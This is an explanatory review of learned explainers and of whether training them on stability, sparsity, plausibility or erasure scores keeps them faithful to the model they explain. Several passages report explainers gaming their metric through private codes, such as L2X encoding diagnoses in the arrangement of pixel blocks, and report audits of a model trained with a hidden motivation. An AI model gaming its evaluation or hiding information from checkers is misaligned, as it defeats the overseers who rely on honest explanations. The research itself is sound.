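# Learned explainers trained on explanation-quality metrics, and whether they stay faithful to the model

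## What is a learned explainer, and what would it mean for one to be faithful?

A learned explainer is a machine-learning model trained to explain the outputs or internal states of another model, called the target model. Most explanation methods run a calculation on the target model for each prediction and return, for example, a ranking of the input's features. A learned explainer instead maps an input straight to an explanation. Nobody can measure the quality of an explanation directly, so developers train the explainer to maximize a measurable stand-in, called a proxy score. The central problem is whether a higher proxy score means a more accurate explanation.

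Suppose a classifier reads chest X-rays and reports whether the heart is enlarged (cardiomegaly). A doctor who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether it is based on the heart or on something incidental, such as the lettering that one hospital adds to its films. The developers therefore train a second network, which receives the same image and highlights the pixels that mattered. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) compared several such networks on 5,600 X-rays, about half of them showing cardiomegaly. In most of these set-ups, a selector network picks out blocks of pixels, and a predictor network, trained alongside it, predicts the diagnosis from those blocks alone. The selector scores higher when the predictor does better. The experiments trained the networks to predict the recorded diagnoses, but the same method can explain a classifier if its outputs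 are used as the targets instead.

### One explanation at a time, or one explainer for all

The simplest way to find out which pixels mattered is to cover part of the X-ray, run the classifier again and measure how much its output changes. Covering one region at a time is misleading when two regions carry the same evidence, because the classifier can still use the region left uncovered. Shapley values address this by averaging each region's effect over different combinations of covered regions. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. For a classifier, the players are the input features and the payoff is the prediction.

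Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier puts the probability of disease at 0.5 when it receives neither of two regions, 0.7 from the heart's outline alone, 0.8 from a hospital tag alone and 0.9 from both. The outline adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after the tag, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The tag's is 0.25, and the two together account for the whole rise of 0.4. In general, with d features and f(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are visible, the value of feature i is

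$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every subset of the other features, so computing it takes many runs of the model. *Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at 2^M for M features. An image cut into a 14-by-14 grid has 196 regions and therefore about 10^59 subsets. Practical methods such as KernelSHAP sample the subsets and fit the values to the results, but they have to start again for every image.

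A learned explainer does most of that computation once, during training, which is why the literature calls the approach amortization. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a network to output Shapley values in a single pass. KernelSHAP took about 454 minutes to explain 1,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. The trained network took 0.04 minutes, after about 694 minutes of training, so on these figures it takes less time overall once there are more than about 1,500 images to explain. More recently, *GRAIL* (2026), a method for explaining time-series models, replaces a calculation that takes 17.9 seconds per heartbeat with a pass about a thousand times faster. Chuang and colleagues warn that a network that has learned the general pattern of explanations can do worse on a particular case than a calculation done for that case alone.

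Besides being fast, learned explainers can give kinds of explanation that KernelSHAP can't. KernelSHAP only assigns numbers to features that someone has already defined, and much of what people want to know about a language model doesn't take that form. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each position. An activation encodes information about the text so far and about what the model is likely to produce next, but a person looking at it sees only numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training a copy of the company's language model, Claude, to turn an activation into a passage of English. No formula produces such a passage, so the usual approach is to have a model write prose explanations.

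### Four properties that can come apart

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Developers also score explanations on sparsity, which is how few features an explanation uses, and stability, which is how little it changes when the input changes slightly or the explainer's random seed changes. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, use "stability" to mean agreement among different explanations of the same prediction, which is a concern with methods that rely on sampling.

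Suppose the X-ray classifier bases its prediction on the hospital tag. An explainer that outlines the heart on every image still does well on three of the four properties. Its maps barely change when the image changes slightly, they cover a small area, and they make sense to a radiologist, who diagnoses cardiomegaly from the size and contour of the heart. But the maps are unfaithful, because they highlight the heart instead of the tag the classifier uses. An explainer that highlights the tag would be faithful, though it would look broken to the radiologist.

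Faithful explanations can also be less sparse. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined classifiers trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They found evidence that the classifiers relied on the markers that label a film's left and right sides, the image borders and the patient's position, and some evidence that they also used the lungs. An accurate map of such a model has to highlight many parts of the image. Faithful explanations can also be less stable, because when a model's reasoning changes abruptly between similar images, its explanations must change too. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats these properties as competing, and the right balance between them as dependent on the task.

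Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, use a substitution to show how independent plausibility and faithfulness are. If an explanation stays the same but the system it describes is replaced by one with a different decision process, readers will find the explanation exactly as convincing as before, even though it is no longer true. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, warn that a false but convincing explanation produces unsupported confidence.

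Asking people therefore cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, they add, no one can supply correct answers to learn from. This second point matters more for learned explainers, because it leaves developers without known-faithful explanations to train on, so every training signal has to be a substitute. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, in which different proxies rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question, because every explanation simplifies and some counterexample will always turn up. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and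 on which inputs.

### What developers train explainers on

The substitutes fall into five groups, which differ in how the target model enters the score.

Some scores need no access to the target model, including stability, sparsity, overlap with regions that people have marked, and human ratings. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) optimizes a stability metric directly by combining the output of existing methods. Those methods do use the model, but the metric only compares explanations with one another. A high score on such a metric can mean very little. In an experiment in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026), a model trained with one term removed from the loss gave every feature of every website in a phishing dataset an importance of zero, and its stability was a perfect 1.0. Human approval is a less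 obvious case. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) conjectures that training language models on human feedback favours plausible accounts of their own answers over faithful ones.

Other scores come from running the target model with the highlighted pixels erased, to see whether its prediction collapses, or with only those pixels kept, to see whether the prediction survives. *DeepFaith* (2025) trains an explainer partly on a faithfulness score and partly on example explanations that had to pass ten different faithfulness metrics. The selectors in the cardiomegaly experiments are similar, except that the scores come from a stand-in model trained together with the explainer.

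A third option is to train the explainer to imitate a slower one. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained networks on noisy but quickly computed estimates of Shapley values. Their analysis shows that random noise in the estimates slows learning but doesn't change its target, whereas the explainer learns any systematic error in the estimates.

Developers can score an explanation of an activation by how closely the activation can be rebuilt from it. In a natural language autoencoder, one network (the verbalizer) turns the activation into text, and another (the reconstructor) tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning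 to the activation. Sparse autoencoders also train on reconstruction, but they describe an activation as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary.

Finally, the score can measure how well an explanation agrees with the target model's measured behavior. In one experiment from *Self-CTRL* (2026), a language model simulates flips of named coins, each with its own bias, and also states each coin's bias. The score is the log-likelihood of the model's own flips under the bias it stated. If the simulated coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, a stated bias of 0.7 scores highest.

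### Goodhart's law, and two ways of being wrong

All of these scores are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a less useful guide once people optimize for it. People choose a proxy because it agrees with real quality on the explanations they have examined. Optimization then searches far beyond those explanations and favours whatever scores highly, even where the score doesn't match real quality.

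Schuff and colleagues found signs of this on the leaderboard for HotpotQA, a benchmark on which systems answer questions and pick out the sentences that support their answers. The leaderboard scores those sentences by their overlap with sentences that people marked. In a crowdsourced study of ten submitted systems, such scores correlated poorly with human ratings of quality and became less informative the longer the field used them. Because the ratings measure how good the explanations seem to users, the study tests the scores as proxies for perceived quality, not for faithfulness.

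An explanation can be bad merely because the explainer is inaccurate. A network trained on too few X-rays may blur its map or put the edge of the heart in the wrong place. Such errors lower both its score and its faithfulness, and more data or a larger network should improve both.

An explainer can also score well in a way the metric's designers did not intend. In the cardiomegaly experiments, a method named L2X selected ten blocks from each X-ray, and its own predictor reached 75.0 percent accuracy from them, close to the 78.0 percent of a model given the whole image. Jethani and colleagues then gave the same selections to an evaluator trained separately on random subsets of each image, and accuracy fell to 54.0 percent, where guessing would give about 50. The blocks held little evidence about the heart, but L2X had encoded the diagnosis in their arrangement, and its predictor had learned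 to decode it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar result for text. In a synthetic setting, verbalizers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes, false wording on which the reconstruction depended.

Researchers call this gaming the metric, though the term doesn't imply intent. Training moves a network's weights in whatever direction raises the score. The selector can raise it by choosing informative pixels or by using a code shared with the predictor, which sometimes takes fewer pixels. It need not represent the metric or its purpose to do either. Further training helps an inaccurate explainer, but it can make one that games the metric better at gaming. The remedy for gaming is to change the score or to check the result with a scorer that wasn't used in training.

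The two categories do not cover every case. An explainer trained to imitate a biased method can do exactly what its designers asked and score well, but still be wrong because it copies the method's errors. Detecting those errors requires evidence about the target model that is independent of that method.

### Where ground truth comes from

Ground truth is a fact about the model or the data that researchers know independently of the explainer. One way to get it is to generate the data themselves. Jethani and colleagues generated examples from eleven random numbers, in which the sign of the eleventh decides which of the others determine the label, so an explanation that omits the eleventh is incomplete. However, synthetic data establishes only what is true of the data. A model trained on it may have learned a different rule that works nearly as well, and a faithful explanation would have to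 describe that rule.

Planting a known behaviour in the model comes closer to testing whether an explanation is faithful. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the pre-pubertal children in a training set for estimating bone age. To confirm that the resulting model relied on the tag, they added it to images the model had placed in other age groups and checked that more than 85 percent moved to the pre-puberty group. Several standard explanation methods (none of them a learned explainer) could reveal a visible tag to someone who knew to look for it. In an accompanying study with 200 people and a dog-breed classifier, none of the three kinds of explanation tested helped participants who had no warning of what might be wrong.

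Anthropic ran a similar test on text explanations, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation. Auditors using natural language autoencoders identified the motivation in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors without them. This is a clear gain, but from a low base. The trained flaw also produced dozens of odd behaviours, and a flaw that arose by accident might leave fewer traces.

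Experiments can establish facts about a model that nobody deliberately built into it. Explanation maps suggested to DeGrave and colleagues that their COVID-19 classifiers used the side markers on X-rays. To test this, they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, and they changed significantly more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size.

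This works well when the explanation names something that a researcher can move or delete. It is harder when a text explanation attributes an unstated suspicion to a model, such as that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they have no ground truth for such claims, because the model's beliefs can't be observed. As a check, they rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic, and the explanations mentioned testing less often.

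## Can an explainer be stable, sparse and convincing while ignoring the model?

An explainer can be stable, sparse and convincing while ignoring the model. None of these three scores requires running the target model, so training on them alone does nothing to make an explainer reflect the model. For each score, there is a trivial explainer that scores perfectly.

### Perfect scores at no cost

The usual measure of stability is how far an explanation can move when the input moves a little. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define a version called max-sensitivity:

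$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|$$

Here Φ(f, x) is the list of importance scores for model f on input x, and r is how far an input can be from x and still count as nearby. Lower values of the metric are better. In practice, Yeh and colleagues sample 50 nearby inputs and take the largest change in the importance scores. Other versions take the average change, or divide the change by the distance between the inputs. Yeh and colleagues point out that any explainer returning the same list for every input gets a perfect zero on all of these versions.

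Another kind of stability score measures how closely an explainer's results agree when it is run several times on the same input. Stradiotti and colleagues average the correlation between the results of ten runs. This is a sensible check on a sampling method such as KernelSHAP, but a learned explainer usually does no sampling after training, so its runs agree perfectly even when its explanations are wrong. Retraining the explainer from several random seeds is a harder test, but networks trained on the same misleading examples can still agree.

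Published stability scores can be good for equally uninformative reasons. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) describes SeeExplainer, which explains predictions about graphs by picking out a subgraph. The paper measures stability as the variation in fidelity between sparsity levels, and SeeExplainer scores close to the ideal value of zero. The paper attributes this to SeeExplainer building its subgraphs directly from the graph's structure, so that they don't depend on parameter settings. The output of a rival method, Eig-Search, depends on a parameter k. This score isn't evidence that SeeExplainer is faithful to the model, though it may well be.

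Sparsity is either a count of the features with non-zero scores or the entropy of the scores, which measures how widely they are spread:

$$\|\phi\|_0 = \#\{i : \phi_i \neq 0\}, \qquad H(\phi) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \quad p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

Four equally important features have an entropy of 2 bits. If one carries 70 percent of the importance and the others 10 percent each, the entropy is about 1.36 bits. A single feature has a count of 1 and an entropy of zero, whichever feature it is.

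For plausibility, the simplest measure is overlap with human annotation. If E is the set of features that the explainer highlights and H is the set that people marked, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|E \cap H|}{|E| + |H|}$$

Suppose radiologists mark 30 regions of a chest X-ray as the heart. A map that highlights 25 regions, 20 of them inside the heart, scores 0.73. A copy of the radiologists' marks scores 1. If the classifier relies on a hospital tag in the corner, an accurate map highlights only the tag and scores 0. Some researchers ask people to rate explanations instead, and the best explainer is then the one whose explanations raters like most.

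An explainer that always highlights the same pixel can score well on stability, sparsity and plausibility while ignoring the model. Another common measure of plausibility is the share of total importance that falls inside the region people marked. If the object always covers the centre of the picture, an explainer that puts all its weight on the central pixel scores 100 percent on this measure. It is also perfectly stable and as sparse as a non-empty explanation can be.

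### A model with a switch

The problem is less obvious than in the central-pixel explainer when an explainer is mostly right. Suppose a model with three input features outputs the value of feature 1 when feature 2, the switch, is positive, and the value of feature 3 otherwise. The switch is positive on 90 percent of inputs. An explainer that always answers "feature 1" is perfectly stable and sparse, but it names the wrong feature on 10 percent of inputs.

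For the input (4, 0.01, −4), the switch is positive, so the output is 4 and the correct explanation, written as a list of scores, is (1, 0, 0). If the switch is lowered by 0.02, the output becomes −4 and the correct explanation becomes (0, 0, 1). The distance between the two explanations is √2, which is about 71 times the distance between the inputs. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach the point where the switch is zero from either side. A correct explainer has to make this jump because the model changes its rule there.

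Demanding stability only between inputs that get the same prediction doesn't help. The model outputs 4 for both (4, 0.01, 4) and (4, −0.01, 4), but the first output comes from feature 1 and the second from feature 3.

| Explainer | Inputs with the wrong feature | Largest change at the switch | Features named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "feature 1" | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Whichever of features 1 and 3 the model used | 0% | 1.41 | 1 |
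| That feature and the switch, equally weighted | 0% | 0.71 | 2 |

The last explainer is the most informative because only it shows that the switch matters, but it also incurs the largest sparsity penalty.

Whether training produces the constant explainer depends on how heavily the developers weight stability. If 4 percent of inputs lie close enough to the switch for a small change to cross it, the second explainer in the table has an average max-sensitivity of 0.04 × 1.41, or about 0.057. If training minimizes the share of wrong answers plus λ times this average, that explainer has a loss of 0.057λ and the constant one has a loss of 0.10. The constant explainer therefore has the lower loss when λ is above about 1.8. The less often the second rule applies, the less leaving it out adds to the loss, which is a problem for anyone using explanations to look for rare behaviour.

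Penalties on squared changes instead favour an explainer that shifts gradually from feature 1 to feature 3 over a band of inputs around the switch, because many small changes add up to a smaller penalty than one large change. Such an explainer is inaccurate throughout the band.

### When smoothing makes explanations more faithful

Stability still has value, because many explanation methods jump far more than the model does, and in those cases the jumps are errors. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a function of two numbers that rises in small steps, alternately with the first number and the second. Its gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input, is (1, 0) at the point (20, 11.9). Taken as an explanation, this implies that only the first number matters, even though raising the second from 11.9 to 15.9 lifts the output from 16 to 18. At (20, 12.1) the gradient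 is (0, 1), which implies the opposite. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives roughly (0.5, 0.5), which is steadier and better describes how the function responds to any sizeable change.

To say "better" precisely they need a second measure, which they call infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

I is a random change to the input, such as blanking out a square of pixels. The first term is the change in the model's output that the explanation predicts, and the second is the actual change. Unlike the stability score, this score requires running the model on the altered input.

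Smoothing replaces each explanation with a weighted average of the explanations of nearby inputs. Yeh and colleagues prove that the smoothed explanation's infidelity is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the average infidelity of the explanations that went into it. C₁ is small when the model responds to changes in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood while the explanations disagree with that response. C₂, which is never more than 1, is small when the neighbouring explanations err in different directions, so that averaging cancels the errors. Smoothing is guaranteed to help when the whole fraction is below 1. If C₁ is 0.04, for instance, C₂ has to be below 0.6. The theorem as printed allows C₁ up to 1/√2, but the denominator is positive only when C₁ is below 1/4, so that is the condition to use.

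The switch fails this condition. For a correct explainer, and for changes that leave the switch alone, the explanation at each neighbouring input predicts exactly how the model responds there. The two quantities that C₁ compares are then identical, so C₁ equals 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. Smoothing makes the explanation less accurate in this case. At (4, 0.01, −4) it produces something like (0.5, 0, 0.5), which predicts that setting feature 1 to zero will lower the output by 2, but the output falls by 4.

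The size of the benefit varied across experiments. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, smoothing the plain gradient cut its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, with a different choice of input changes, max-sensitivity fell by about half but infidelity only fell from 0.25 to 0.24. The most useful result for training is from an MNIST experiment that varied the amount of smoothing. As the radius grew from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then rose, so optimizing stability alone would overshoot the radius with the lowest infidelity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of explanation metrics, also warns that averaging explanations over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness, and treats the result of Yeh and colleagues as an exception that holds under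 certain assumptions.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They trained two classifiers on captioned pictures of birds and frogs, one that relied on the picture and one that relied on the caption, and asked 16 people to tell from an explanation which kind of model it came from. In this test, making the explanation more stable by smoothing the gradient helped much less than minimizing infidelity directly. Smoothing cut the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38 but raised people's accuracy only from 47 to 50 percent, or one more correct answer out of 32. The explanation that minimized infidelity directly brought accuracy to 88 percent.

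Changing the model can also make explanations more stable and faithful. On an MNIST classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, the gradient explanation had an infidelity of 0.36, compared with 2.42 on the ordinary classifier, and its max-sensitivity was also far lower. This approach suits developers who are free to retrain, but not auditors, who need to explain the deployed model.

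### Caps and penalties on sparsity

*Comparables XAI* (2026), which explains a prediction by adjusting step by step from a similar example, adds sparsity and three other readability terms to its training loss alongside faithfulness. The paper acknowledges that these terms reduce faithfulness and leaves the balance to be set for each application. Dropping another feature always lowers a sparsity penalty like this one, even when the model uses that feature.

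A fixed cap on the number of features works differently. In its main tests, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) limits each explanation to five features and then minimizes the error in approximating the model. Using four features instead of five does not itself improve the score, so the optimizer only targets accuracy. It had a lower error than LIME, a widely used method, on 15 of 16 datasets and tied on the other. The cap can still be too low for a model that uses eight features, but the score then includes the resulting error. Feature dictionaries for language models similarly trade sparsity against reconstruction accuracy.

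### Why human annotations hide shortcuts

An explainer trained on plausibility learns to pick the evidence people would use, whether or not the model uses it. Plausibility is the most tempting of the three scores to train on because people read the explanations, but the annotators who mark the evidence know nothing about the target model. They mark what a person would use, usually with the correct answer in front of them, so the explanations are right only when the model happens to rely on the same evidence. The errors are therefore concentrated in the cases where the model departs from human reasoning, and finding those cases is the main reason for wanting an explanation.

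More annotation doesn't fix this, since better annotations only give a more accurate picture of human reasoning. Explanations can also look plausible with very few annotations. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) trained networks to highlight the words that led a classifier to label a movie review positive or negative. With human annotations on only 0.5 percent of the training reviews, the highlights scored around 0.75 out of 1 for agreement with people.

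Their user study shows what can go wrong. Annotators saw reviews with highlighted words and guessed whether the model had classified each one as positive or negative. One method, A2R+P, had scored well on overlap with human highlights. But its highlights pointed to the correct answer even though its model often gave the wrong one, so people guessed the model's prediction correctly only 41.2 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. They were also more confident with A2R+P than with any other trained method. The sample was small (50 reviews and five annotators), but the mechanism is clear enough.

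Plausibility is more useful as a test of the model once the explanation is known to be faithful. Stradiotti and colleagues train a filter that withholds a prediction when its explanation is poor. In their simulated tests, an explanation had to be plausible and score above the bottom tenth for both faithfulness and stability. A faithful map highlighting the hospital tag would fail on plausibility, and the system would rightly withhold the prediction. Training the explainer to pass the plausibility test would remove this warning about the model.

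### UNIREX and the attempt to train on everything

UNIREX was an early attempt to avoid the problem by training on several goals together. Its loss is a weighted sum of the classifier's task error, a plausibility term that measures how much the highlights differ from human marks, and a faithfulness term. The faithfulness term uses two erasure scores, comprehensiveness (how much the model's confidence falls without the highlighted words; higher is better) and sufficiency (how much it falls with only those words; lower is better).

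Across five datasets, the version trained on plausibility without the faithfulness term had the best plausibility and the worst faithfulness of all the methods that used human marks. On the movie reviews, it scored 0.142 for comprehensiveness and 0.255 for sufficiency. Adding the faithfulness term improved these to 0.319 and 0.167 (lower sufficiency is better) and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. Plausibility and faithfulness were therefore compatible, at least on this task. Sentiment is an easy case, however, because the words people see as positive or negative are mostly the ones a classifier needs.

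In the version of UNIREX with two separate networks, the faithfulness term trains only the classifier, which learns to rely on whatever the explainer highlights. Comparisons by Chan and colleagues show that it can learn to do this even when the highlights are implausible or random. When they used the words people had marked as the explanation, plausibility was 100 by definition, and comprehensiveness after training was 0.232. When they highlighted only the words people had not marked, comprehensiveness was 0.242, although sufficiency did separate the two, at 0.249 for the marked words and 0.357 for the unmarked ones. Random highlights reached a comprehensiveness of 0.171, above the 0.119 that integrated gradients, a standard method, achieved on an ordinary classifier.

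This is a reasonable way to build a new classifier that comes with explanations, but it can't explain an existing model because it changes that model into a different one.

### Explanations trained on simulated human decisions

More recent work replaces human marks with a measure of whether explanations help people. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen 3.6, to help readers tell whether a person or an AI wrote a short social-media post. Its explanations are lists of hints, each beginning with "Look for", and don't include a verdict.

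They first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw posts with hints from three leading language models and were right only 51.3 percent of the time. From these decisions they trained a simulator, a set of small networks that predicts how readers will answer given a post and its hints. It predicted individual answers with 71.0 percent accuracy on new posts. Without the hints, a simulator of the same kind managed 60.8 percent, so the wording of the hints clearly matters to readers. Reinforcement learning then adjusted Qwen to raise the reward

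$$r = \max\{1 + \log q,\ -5\}$$

where q is the simulator's probability that a reader answers correctly. Hints that leave readers at 50 percent earn 0.31, and hints that bring them to 90 percent earn 0.89.

The result also held in a randomized experiment with 693 people. Readers who saw the trained hints were right an estimated 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 to 55.1 percent for the three comparison methods. Hints trained on an AI judge's preferences scored lowest. The judge usually chose hints that suggested a human author, even when an AI had written the post. This is good evidence that the explanations that help people answer correctly differ from those a judge prefers.

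Shu and colleagues did not test faithfulness, and their result is not evidence of it. The reward compares the reader's answer with the true origin of the post, not with Qwen's own classification. A hint could therefore earn the full reward by naming a feature that has no influence on how Qwen would classify the post. It could also earn the reward by giving the answer away. On AI-written posts in the original data, readers were right 65.3 percent of the time when the hints used words associated with AI writing, such as "polished" or "balanced", and 37.3 percent when the hints used words associated with people, such as "typo". The comparison is observational, but it suggests that readers treat a hint's vocabulary as the answer. The reward doesn't distinguish hints that work this way from hints that teach readers to see the evidence.

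One comparison method shows how loosely the two goals are connected. It trained Qwen to write hints and then make its own judgement, and rewarded it when the judgement was correct. Those judgements reached 85.7 percent accuracy, but people who read the hints were right only 54.6 percent of the time. The hints from the simulator are plainly better for helping people spot AI text, but neither result is much help in understanding why Qwen classified a post as it did.

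### Training on plausibility and measuring faithfulness separately

The direct test is to train on one of these scores and then evaluate faithfulness with a different measure. Such tests seem rare. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found one clear example, and it trains the target model instead of a separate explainer.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, built a dataset of clothing images pasted onto photographic backgrounds and planted shortcuts in it. In one version, a coloured square in the corner usually indicates the type of clothing; in others, the background or an overall colour tint does. They trained image classifiers with extra loss terms that pushed the classifier's gradient map onto the clothing. This is plausibility training, with the outline of the clothing as the human annotation.

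The maps improved much more than the classifiers did. The share of importance that fell on the clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average. If a classifier has stopped using the shortcut, its accuracy should rise on images where the shortcut no longer works, but this accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. The improvement was also mostly limited to gradient-based explanations, the family used in training. It was weaker and less consistent for methods such as LIME and SHAP, which test the classifier on altered inputs. Fidelity, measured by altering features in order of their supposed importance, rose in some settings and fell in others.

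Using the same outlines to remove everything but the clothing from the classifier's training images worked better. This raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, because it took away the shortcut itself. However, it improved the maps' appearance less and often lowered their fidelity scores.

The clearest mismatch came from combining all the training terms on images where the coloured square was almost always informative. The classifier came to rely more on the clothing, and the maps moved onto it too, but fidelity fell for the explanation methods tested. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this as the maps moving further than the classifier did, so that they understated how much it still depended on the square. Maps of the original classifier could score well on fidelity because they highlighted the square.

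## Do metrics that query the model resist being optimized?

Metrics that run the target model resist optimization better than stability, sparsity and plausibility do, but only while the model stays fixed. An explainer that ignores a fixed model scores badly on them. If developers can also change the model, even random explanations can get near-perfect scores. These metrics also depend on how the model responds to altered inputs unlike anything in its training data.

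### Removing the evidence, or keeping nothing else

The two most widely used metrics of this kind are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the erasure scores in UNIREX's loss. Let f(x) be the probability that the model assigns to its original prediction on input x, and let R be the set of words that the explanation selects. Then

$$\mathrm{comp}(R) = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{suff}(R) = f(x) - f(x_R)$$

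where x∖R is the input without the selected words and x_R contains only those words.

As an invented example, suppose a sentiment classifier gives "Superb and never dull" a 0.95 probability of being positive. It gives 0.90 to "Superb" alone, 0.85 to "and never dull", 0.40 to "never" alone and 0.60 to "Superb and dull".

| Selected word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
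|---|---|---|
| "Superb" | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| "never" | 0.55 | 0.35 |

In a film review that says "Superb" and "never dull", highlighting "Superb" scores better on sufficiency because that word supports the prediction by itself, while highlighting "never" scores better on comprehensiveness because without it "dull" counts against the film. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They don't regard this as measurement error. Highlighting a word can mean that the prediction depends on it or that the word is enough to produce the prediction. These are different claims about the model, and which one matters depends on what the explanation is for. An explainer trained on only one of these scores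 learns to make only one of the claims.

### What a model does with fragments

A classifier trained on whole reviews hasn't been trained to assign probabilities to fragments like "superb and dull" or "never". If the probability falls after a deletion, the model may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to an unfamiliar input, and the score can't distinguish between the two. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem. It affects images too, since a grey square over the heart makes an X-ray unlike any in the training set. Filling the gap with noise or a blur instead may produce a different score.

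One remedy is to retrain the model on inputs that lack the selected features and measure how much its accuracy drops. But the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining, as Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues point out in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023). Another remedy is to include randomly masked inputs in the model's original training, so that the masked inputs used to test explanations resemble its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this part of its definition of faithfulness, which requires that importance scores predict the effects of a given family of input changes to within a set tolerance and that the model's training covered changes of that kind. Auditors usually can't require this of a model that has already been trained.

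### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, asked why people use methods such as LIME and SHAP at all if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation. One could search directly for the explanation with the best score. In their set-up, an explanation ranks all L words of a sentence by importance. Comprehensiveness is then the average drop in the model's output as words disappear one by one, starting with the most important:

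$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^{(l)})\bigr]$$

Here x̃⁽ˡ⁾ is the sentence without its l most important words. Sufficiency, σ, is the corresponding average as words are added to an empty sentence, most important first. The search maximizes κ − σ.

The sentences in Zhou and Shah's data average 19 words, which can be ranked in about 10^17 ways, too many to try. However, both scores are sums with one term for each number of words removed or restored, so the start of a ranking already has a partial score. Zhou and Shah therefore used a beam search, which tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 best beginnings, extends each with every remaining word, and again keeps the best 100, until the rankings are complete.

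They tested it on a classifier that labels sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness κ | Sufficiency σ | κ − σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search took 4.37 seconds, slightly less time than LIME. A version that kept only one beginning at each step took 0.38 seconds and still scored 0.697.

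A search should score well on the metric it optimizes, so Zhou and Shah looked for signs that the search had exploited the metric. The search also did best on a different metric, the share of words one must delete to change the model's decision, at 25.2 percent compared with 28.1 percent for LIME. Deleting only the search's top-ranked word changed 25.0 percent of decisions, about the same as for LIME. Zhou and Shah also added random noise to the rankings to test whether the search had picked words that matter only in one peculiar fragment. With the noise, the search's scores on two metrics fell slightly faster than those of the other methods but remained the best.

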